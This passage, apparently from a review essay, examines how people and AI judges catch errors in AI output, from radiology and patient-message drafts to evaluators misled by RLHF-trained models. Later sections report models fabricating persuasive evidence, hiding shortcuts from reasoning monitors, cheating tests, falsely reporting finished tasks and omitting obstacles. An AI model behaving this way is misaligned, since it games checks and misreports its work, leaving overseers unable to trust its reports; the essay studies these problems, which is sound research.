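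False reassurance from an AI can also change how radiologists search an image. AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median catch rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the abnormality, and readers looked for less time. The Bayesian calculation treats the radiologist's own evidence as fixed, but a reader who trusts the AI may gather less of it. This would lower the reader's own d', and changing the weights afterward could not make up for the loss.

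### How both mistakes can be real

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists give AI too little weight, while the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that they rely on it too much. The findings differ partly because Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight on the AI across all cases, whereas Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happened when the AI was wrong. A radiologist who gives an AI too little weight overall can still do worse on the cases it gets wrong than they would have done alone.

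For example, suppose half of all scans are abnormal, an AI's yes-or-no verdict is right 85% of the time, and a radiologist whose errors are independent of the AI's has a d' of 1.5. The table shows how often the radiologist would be right, depending on the weight b the radiologist gives the AI's verdict.

| Weight on the AI | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reads alone) | 77% | 77% | 77% |
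| 0.26, as in the X-ray experiment | 85% | 67% | 83% |
| 1, the ideal weight | 97% | 34% | 88% |

The radiologist who gives the AI a weight of 0.26 trusts it far too little, which lowers overall accuracy by five points. Yet the same radiologist's accuracy on the AI's mistakes falls from 77% to 67%, which looks like over-reliance. The ideal reader does even worse on those mistakes, because trusting the AI as much as the evidence justifies sometimes means following it when it is wrong. A low score on wrong suggestions therefore doesn't prove that a reader trusts the AI too much. Researchers also need to know how the reader does when the AI is right, and how the reader would have done alone.

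This can't fully explain the mammogram results, because an ideal reader would still correct wrong suggestions more often than change correct ones, and the inexperienced readers did not. The circumstances also encouraged trust, because readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and each suggestion was a ready-made answer, whereas radiologists in the X-ray experiment saw the AI's probabilities and had to choose their own. People may therefore give an AI too much weight in one setting and too little in another, or do both on different cases in the same setting.

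### The form of the advice

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* directly tested how the form of advice affects people, though with word puzzles instead of scans. The 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI. Others got a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. The last group got evidence for and against, but no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

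A hit here means finding a theme that is present, not catching an AI error. Without AI, people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a criterion of about 1.16. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 on their own, by 0.34 with an explanation and by 0.21 with the exploration tools. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups. People with more knowledge of the task had a higher d', but their criterion was no different.

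The experiment shows that advice can change which errors people make without noticeably changing how many they make. This change may not be a harmful bias. People started with a very strict criterion, and recommendations moved them towards neutral, which would be an improvement if themes were common or missing them had serious consequences. There is also little evidence that a plain recommendation moves the criterion more than evidence alone does, because the two effects differ by only 0.10 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. The difference from evidence alone is clearer for a recommendation with an explanation, at 0.25. People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone and 28.9 with a plain recommendation.

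If an AI's recommendations made radiologists more willing to report abnormalities, hospitals would put more healthy patients through follow-up tests.

### Combinations of people and AI in general

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

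The combination beat both the person and the AI when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the X-ray experiment, the AI was better than most of the radiologists, so the combination's poor result fits this pattern.

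Comparing a combination of person and AI with the better of their two measured scores is somewhat unfair to the combination, because chance will sometimes inflate the higher score. This matters most when the person and the AI are about equally good, and it seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as −0.54. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

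Newer studies do not show that the problem has gone away. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Explanations made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, but in this one people gained more from AI when it came with an explanation. Combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between those experiments could be the cause.

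Most experiments are also too short to show how people's reliance changes with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, which 389 radiologists read at a hospital system that introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They disagreed with only 2–3% of its "no clot" results throughout.

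Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. Agreement rates can't distinguish these explanations, and patients' death rates, which hardly changed, are too insensitive to do so. Follow-up scans help only a little. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice and the patient had another scan within 30 days, radiologist and AI agreed in 54% of cases that the later scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

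After five years of using the AI tool, some radiologists still rejected half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, at least one group must often have been wrong.

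## Doctors checking AI-drafted messages under time pressure

When patients message their doctor through an online portal, an AI system may write the whole reply for the doctor to edit and send, whereas a radiologist who uses an AI tool still writes the report. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help with patient messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

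Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch mistakes in these drafts. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington and gave them 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review, edit and "send" in a simulation. Four of the drafts had a serious flaw:

- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
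- no response to urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each flaw, and only one doctor fixed all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited, so in roughly a quarter of cases, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that studies of AI drafts commonly measure how much clinicians change them. That measure can't show whether the clinician found the error.

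In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance, 80% said it reduced their mental workload and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. This is plausible given research on rare targets, but all the doctors worked from drafts and saw the same number of flaws, so the study can't separate this explanation from others, such as fatigue or the drafts' fluent style. It also can't show how many of these doctors would have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug if they had written the reply themselves.

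Neither summary of the study gives a false alarm rate, so we can't calculate d'. A false alarm would also be hard to define here, because doctors may change a correct draft to make it sound more like them.

### Missing warnings and wrong statements

The absence of an urgent warning can be a highly valid cue with almost no salience. It is harder to spot than a misspelt medicine, which the doctor can see in the draft and compare with what they know. The advice about stomach viruses might suit most vomiting children, and nothing in it looks odd. The evidence against it is in the patient's message. To catch the flaw, the doctor has to work out from that message what a good reply would contain, then notice that the draft doesn't contain it.

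*For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes from speech, also says that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. But according to the summary of the messaging study in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the doctors caught omissions about as often as wrong statements, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

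This is weak evidence that omissions are no harder to catch than wrong statements. There seem to have been only two flaws of each kind, or about 40 judgments per kind, so chance could hide a difference of 20 percentage points. The omissions were also more dangerous than the wrong statements. Ideally, doctors would notice a missing emergency warning more often than a typo, so similar catch rates may mean that the omissions were harder to see.

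AI judges show a much clearer difference between detecting added or altered facts and detecting missing ones. Fox and colleagues tested language models that check an AI-written clinical note against the consultation transcript. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one fact, which they removed, altered or added in the flawed version. Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

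In practice, a judge sees one note without a matching note to compare it with. The table shows how often different methods flagged individual notes.

| How the AI judge works | Added or altered facts caught | Omissions caught | Sound notes wrongly flagged | d' for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT model, one overall score | 59% | 5% | 6% | −0.1 |
| Gemini model, same prompt | 91% | 20% | 2% | 1.2 |
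| GPT model, lists the facts and checks each in separate steps | – | 25% | 3% | 1.2 |
| GPT model, does the same within one prompt | – | 37% | 6% | 1.2 |

The GPT judge that gave an overall score could not detect omissions at all. Fox and colleagues tried rewording its instructions, asking it eight times and letting a program optimise the prompt, but these changes mostly shifted its criterion, which is how readily it flagged a note. It did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which replaces a search for something missing with a series of specific checks. The two versions of this method have the same sensitivity (d') and differ only in their criterion.

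The choice of model also matters. Gemini did as well with the simple prompt as the GPT model did with a list of facts, although Gemini was allowed a little reasoning and the GPT model was allowed none when it used the simple prompt. Working from a list raised Gemini's catch rate on a smaller set of notes only from 16.5% to 22%, while its false alarm rate stayed at 2%. But even Gemini caught more than four times as many added or altered facts as omissions.

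Fox and colleagues tentatively conclude that AI judges show the asymmetry and human reviewers do not. They cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50% of omissions. Fox and colleagues tested the list of facts only on AI judges, but it may be worth trying with people too. Before reading the draft, a doctor could write down the two or three things a reply must contain.

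### Experts checking an AI's scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) does give a false alarm rate, for an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted.

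If we count a low agreement rating as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound scores. This gives

d' = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

c = −½ (−0.15 − 1.28) = 0.72

The experts could tell wrong scores from sound ones to some degree, but they were reluctant to flag scores as wrong. About a quarter of the scores in this analysis were planted errors, so an even stricter criterion, about 1.0, would minimise total errors. This calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

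Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and still only 55% of those four points off, the largest possible error on a five-point scale. With the same 10% false-alarm rate, d' rises from 0.73 for two-point errors to 1.41 for four-point errors.

Real errors may be even harder to catch, because Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that the experts could not have verified from the video. The scores treated as correct are also debatable, because one researcher chose them, partly based on the AI's comments, and the experts' own first scores agreed only moderately with each other.

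Experts who noticed an error often left their own score unchanged. The experts revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was sound. Even if every revision after a planted error came from someone who had noticed it, experts left their score unchanged for about half of the errors they noticed. An expert who has already given a sensible score should keep it when the AI's score is wrong, though Dong and colleagues treat the unchanged scores as a gap between detecting an error and acting on it.

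Having their own score also seems to have limited the harm from the errors they missed. By Dong and colleagues' figures, only about 11 of the 312 scores on planted errors moved towards the wrong answer. A doctor who starts from the AI's draft lacks this protection, because any error the doctor misses goes to the patient.

### Working against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied the time pressure on people solving logic puzzles with an AI's help. In each puzzle, they chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so always copying it would score 0.70 on average.

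One group saw the recommendation with the puzzle. A second group saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles with no recommendation, and a fourth group never got recommendations. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen. One counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero, though nothing happened if people took longer. Over-reliance here means the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

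In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The arrows in the table show the change from no timers to timers.

| AI recommendation | Seconds per puzzle | Score | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 → 41 | 0.58 → 0.59 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 48 → 39 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 51% → 56% |
| Shown after a first answer | 65 → 56 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 37% → 42% |
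| Random mix | 61 → 44 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 59% → 65% |

The timers made everyone faster with little loss of accuracy, except perhaps in the mixed group. The rise in over-reliance among people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle could be due to chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with timers kept working fast without them, which would have hidden part of the timers' effect.

Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers. This time, over-reliance rose clearly under time pressure when the recommendation came with the puzzle (p = 0.008). It was also higher than in the group that had to answer first. Accuracy was still similar across the three groups that got AI help, possibly because hurried people also accepted more of the good recommendations. That would be a change in criterion more than in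 sensitivity.

Swaroop and colleagues attribute the effect to anchoring. People start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it as they think, and time pressure makes them stop adjusting sooner. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer removes the anchor, but it added about 17 seconds per puzzle in the first experiment. Swaroop and colleagues also cite an earlier study of people who answered first, in which time pressure raised or lowered reliance depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

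Some people over-relied on the AI much more than others. Participants who were in the more reliant half early in the session tended to be in it later too, while personality questionnaires predicted over-reliance only weakly. Only the less reliant half did better with AI help than both the AI alone and people without help. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers split participants by how often they accepted bad advice.

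People who over-relied on the AI were also faster, but the strength of this link is unclear. The paper reports a correlation of −0.04 with p = 0.0008, but with about 138 people, a p-value that small would require a correlation of about −0.28. It is also unclear whether working quickly led people to over-rely on the AI or over-relying made them faster, since accepting an answer is quicker than working one out.

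Time pressure reduces accuracy more when the reviewer has to search. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high. The reported averages imply that people caught about 95% of targets under low pressure and 85% under high, while false alarms rose from about 13% to 17%. So sensitivity (d') fell from about 2.7 to 2.0, and response bias (c) stayed close to neutral. People were slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), so the aid did not make up for the loss.

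Passport officers also work under time pressure, with reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people matching faces with an automated system's help relied on it more when they had less time. It also cites earlier work in which even professional face examiners, like novices, did worse when they saw the faces for 2 seconds instead of 30.

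Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies probably face both problems. The draft acts as an anchor, and doctors have to search the patient's message to find what the draft left out. But none of these experiments used doctors or written replies, so the size of the effect on message review is unknown.

### When checking is worth its cost

AI drafts save time only if checking them takes less time than writing a reply. The scoping review found that many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had more to review. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to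 Patients* (2026), which covers an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, reports that errors in drafts can also take up doctors' time.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives an example with a business brief that contains nine figures. Checking each figure takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27 minutes. An error that reaches the client costs 10 hours, or 600 minutes, to put right. If a full check catches every error, it pays when

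share of drafts with an error × 600 > 27

which means when more than 4.5% of drafts are flawed.

A 27-minute check that catches only a third of errors, the share the doctors caught, prevents a third as much harm as one that catches them all, so the break-even point rises to 13.5%. False alarms would raise it further. A shorter check can still be worthwhile at the same catch rate. If a doctor spends one minute comparing a draft with the patient's message, and a missed error again means 10 hours of lost time, checking breaks even when just 0.5% of drafts are flawed.

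Lijo also works out how long a reviewer should spend. In his model, checking is a search in which the chance of finding an error that is there rises with time, quickly at first and then more slowly:

chance of finding it in V minutes = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error. The reviewer should keep going until one more minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute of later trouble. If an error costs c minutes when it escapes and R minutes when the reviewer finds and repairs it, the best checking time is

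V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

and q is the share of drafts with an error. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, q† is 0.85%. The reviewer should not check at all if errors are rarer than that, but should spend about 12 minutes per draft if 10% are flawed.

Under the assumed search curve, errors escape at the same rate, 0.85%, whenever checking is worthwhile. As the AI improves, a reviewer who knows its error rate checks less, and the two changes cancel out. The client gets the work sooner but with just as many errors. The escape rate is only approximately constant if the reviewer stops at the first error found.

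Trusting the AI too much is worse than trusting it too little. Suppose more than 8.5% of drafts are flawed. In the model, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. Its instructions stated the costs in the example and how often drafts contained an error. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5% it checked every figure in about half of its reviews, and at 10% and above it checked every figure in all of them. When the instructions gave the rate as 3% but the true rate was 30%, it made no checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs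 went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. Warning it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped.

The AI reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it, but people can miss errors that are in front of them, as the experts did with the wrong video scores. Giving doctors more time, or telling them the true error rate, may therefore help them less than it helped the AI.

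Reviewers can't sensibly decide how carefully to check drafts unless someone has measured how often the drafts are flawed. To be 95% confident that no more than 4.5% are flawed, a hospital would need to check about 67 drafts and find no errors. This assumes that the checkers catch every flawed draft. If they catch only a third, the same result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13.5%.

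## Evaluators misled by models trained to please them

A measured catch rate applies only to the kinds of mistake it was measured on. If a supplier retrains the AI that drafts a hospital's replies, the AI's errors may become rarer, but they may also become harder to see, particularly if the retraining rewards drafts that doctors approve.

The usual way to train a language model on people's ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the language model until its outputs get higher predicted ratings. The predicted ratings can rise because the outputs have improved or because bad outputs no longer show the signs that made people reject them.

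### How training uses up a cue

Suppose 30 of every 100 contract summaries are flawed, and a reviewer adds up three independent cues with a neutral criterion, for a d' of 1.39. The reviewer approves about 60 of the summaries, 7 of them flawed. If training then makes the AI write only summaries of the kind this reviewer approves, the flawed share falls from 30% to 12%. But the remaining flaws are all ones that looked acceptable to the reviewer, so a second check by the same standard would catch some of them only because a reviewer's impression varies from one reading to the next. If a company trains on its reviewers' verdicts and then relies on the same reviewers as a final safeguard, the final review partly repeats the check already used in training.

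Training can also remove a cue without improving the work. If the AI learns to write every paragraph in the same measured tone, an overconfident paragraph no longer signals a flawed summary, and the d' of that cue falls from 0.8 to 0. A reviewer who knows this and ignores tone still has a combined d' of 1.13, while one who keeps giving tone the same weight as the other cues has a combined d' of 0.92. If flawed summaries end up with the better tone, and the cue's d' drops to −0.4, the second reviewer's combined d' falls to 0.69.

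### Three minutes for a question, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training leads a model to mislead evaluators when nobody is trying to make it deceptive. They compared people's judgments of the model's outputs before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of nearly 4,000 words, then argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading all of it would take about 15 minutes, so they had to search for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument.

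In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests (34 on average).

Evaluators saw each question only once and did not know which version of the model had produced the output. They rated their confidence that the output was correct in steps of 25%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

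The team tried two rewards for the question-answering model. One predicted the verdicts of readers who had worked without a time limit, and the other predicted users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two chatbots' answers. There were too few human ratings of programs to train on, so the team rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward stood in for the judgment of evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

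| Task and reward | Change in approval of all outputs | Flawed outputs approved | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts of untimed readers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose, but approval of flawed outputs rose by 24.1 and 23.5 percentage points on the questions and by 18.3 points on the programs. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

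The evaluators got worse despite trying just as hard. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two question-answering conditions and for 90% in programming. The programming result is less certain because it is based on only ten people (p = 0.049).

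### Lower sensitivity or a laxer standard

The rise in approved flaws could reflect lower sensitivity, a laxer criterion or both. Telling these apart requires the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that evaluators rejected. Wen and colleagues do not report this rate, but their other figures show roughly how it changed.

Wrong verdicts consist of approved flawed outputs and rejected correct ones. Approvals consist of approved flawed outputs and approved correct ones. Subtracting approvals from wrong verdicts therefore cancels out the flawed outputs:

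share of wrong verdicts − share approved = p × (2F − 1)

Here p is the share of outputs that are correct, and F is the false alarm rate. Because p barely changed, F must have moved in the same direction as the left-hand side. For programs, the left-hand side rose by only 0.1 points (14.4 minus 14.3), so the false alarm rate hardly changed. It fell slightly with the Chatbot Arena reward and rose with the reward based on untimed readers.

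After the models were trained, evaluators approved far more flawed outputs but about the same share of correct ones, or fewer. Their sensitivity therefore fell, since evaluators who had only become more lenient would have approved more correct outputs too. For programs, the figures imply that d' dropped from about 0.86 to 0.37. For questions, d' seems to have started at about 0.4 and ended below zero, which would mean that wrong answers looked better than right ones. These are rough estimates, because the approval rates for flawed outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The wrong options were also the ones that had tempted the most people when the question set was made, which helps explain the low initial d'.

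The criterion, c, also rose, from about −0.11 to 0.13 for programs, although the evaluators probably applied the same standard as before. The midpoint between the two curves, where c is 0, moves when flawed outputs start to look better, so a reviewer whose threshold hasn't changed appears more reluctant to flag outputs. A manager who noticed only the change in c might tell reviewers to be stricter. They would catch more flaws but also reject more correct programs.

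Evaluators also became surer of their mistakes. They more often approved wrong answers to questions with 100% confidence, and incorrect programs with 75% confidence. This is a problem for AISI's idea of giving more weight to raters' confident judgments, at least when training has made the errors convincing. The evidence on confidence is weaker than the rest, though, because the payment scheme discouraged evaluators from answering "50%".

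### What the trained models did differently

The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After training, its invented evidence became more persuasive. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up statistics about benefits to the British and American economies, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Evaluators noticed when the original model argued for one answer and then the other, as it sometimes did, but the trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

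The trained model's programs also had fewer obvious warning signs. Evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

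The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. The evaluators responded by relying more on their own tests, which were a weak check because the training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests. A reviewer could instead treat hard-to-follow code as a warning sign and reject it.

To check whether any training would have had this effect, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for output that was actually correct, and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and approval of flawed outputs rose much less. The question-answering model's arguments became unconvincing because the training hadn't rewarded convincing ones, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This is good evidence that the damage came from what the original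 training rewarded.

A "probe" is a small classifier trained to recognise from a model's internal activity when something is wrong. One probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but a version of it did little better than guessing on the programs produced after RLHF. Planted sabotage may therefore be a poor test of tools meant to catch errors that ordinary training has made convincing.

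Tone and length are probably among the easiest things for training to change, since neither depends on getting the answer right. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive (Hosking and colleagues, 2023) or are long-winded (Kabir and colleagues, 2023). They also describe work by Singhal and colleagues (2023) in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer website wrote longer answers of lower quality. A long explanation can still help a reviewer who has time to check it, because it contains more claims that could prove false. A reviewer with three minutes and a long passage is more likely to rely on the explanation instead of checking.

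The experiment used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than those of 2026. A stronger model might respond to the same training by getting more answers right, which a model with little room to improve cannot do. But its remaining errors would probably be subtler and even harder to find in three minutes. In the programming test, the model trained against a simple imitation of its reviewers. Training on their actual verdicts might have had a larger or smaller effect.

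### Shortcuts and obstacles that go unmentioned

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning includes a shortcut, such as writing a program that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem, readers have an unusually valid cue that the answer is flawed. Training can weaken this cue as well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) write in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took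 without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone searching the model's reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts fell by more than half during the run, when they probably became more common. If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are proportional to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The large drop in suspicious words may therefore be partly because the model described shortcuts more briefly or in other terms.

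In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though only two runs were compared. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy keeps the cue valid, but it means Google does not use the cue directly in training.

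A reviewer who reads only the final report depends even more on what the model includes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that these two models, released in November 2026, did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

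An unmentioned obstacle is hard to catch because the report looks complete, as the doctors' drafts did when warnings were missing. It is less clear that training for approval caused the omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the larger model, Astra, is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. This is a commentator's impression, and a model could also leave out obstacles because its training favoured short reports. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help settle such questions.

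### Undetected errors in automated safety research

The stakes are higher when the outputs under review are evidence about whether an AI is safe. Some developers hope to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the agents have no hidden aims and do not sabotage the work.

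They start with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty in an experiment, and judge how much that reveals about what it would do. If researchers use human judgments to train agents for this work, the agents' remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice, as with the contract summaries that pass the reviewer's check.

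Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. For instance, an agent testing a model for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model. Agents may also produce more research than people can check carefully, or rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

The other half of the argument is that studies by agents with the same weights and training may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose researchers start out thinking a new AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and run ten studies. Each study always gives a reassuring result if the AI is safe, and does so half the time if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability that the AI is unsafe from 50% to 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a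 mistaken assumption that would make them reassuring whether or not the AI is safe, that probability is 4.8%, about fifty times higher. More studies based on the same assumption would hardly reduce it. A reader who treated the ten as independent would make the same mistake as the radiologists who counted one shadow twice, and no individual study would contain an error that a reviewer could flag.

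A good reply to the first half is that surviving errors can be hard to see without being more numerous. In the contract example, training on approval cut the flawed share by more than half, even though the reviewer could no longer find the flaws that remained. Human researchers also write to convince reviewers, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, and science has progressed anyway. They also concede that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. Their examples include Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, which falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time.

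Much of the work can also be scored without relying on anyone's impression of it. A proof checker or a complete set of tests gives a reward that persuasive writing cannot raise, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less. Evaluators also differ in how much their errors overlap. On the dispute photographs, AI models tended to share each other's errors but not people's, so checks by people and by unrelated methods should reduce the risk of shared errors.

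The reply is weakest for the most important judgments. For example, no test suite can check whether an honesty experiment predicts how a far more capable system will behave. In most sciences, later results would expose a mistaken judgment like this, but here the mistake may not come to light until a dangerous system is released. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good judgment carries over to tasks they can't, but they would need some way to predict whether it does. Or they could break a hard judgment into parts small enough for people to check reliably, but someone would still have to decide how much the parts depend on each other.

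## Raters checking factual claims with AI help

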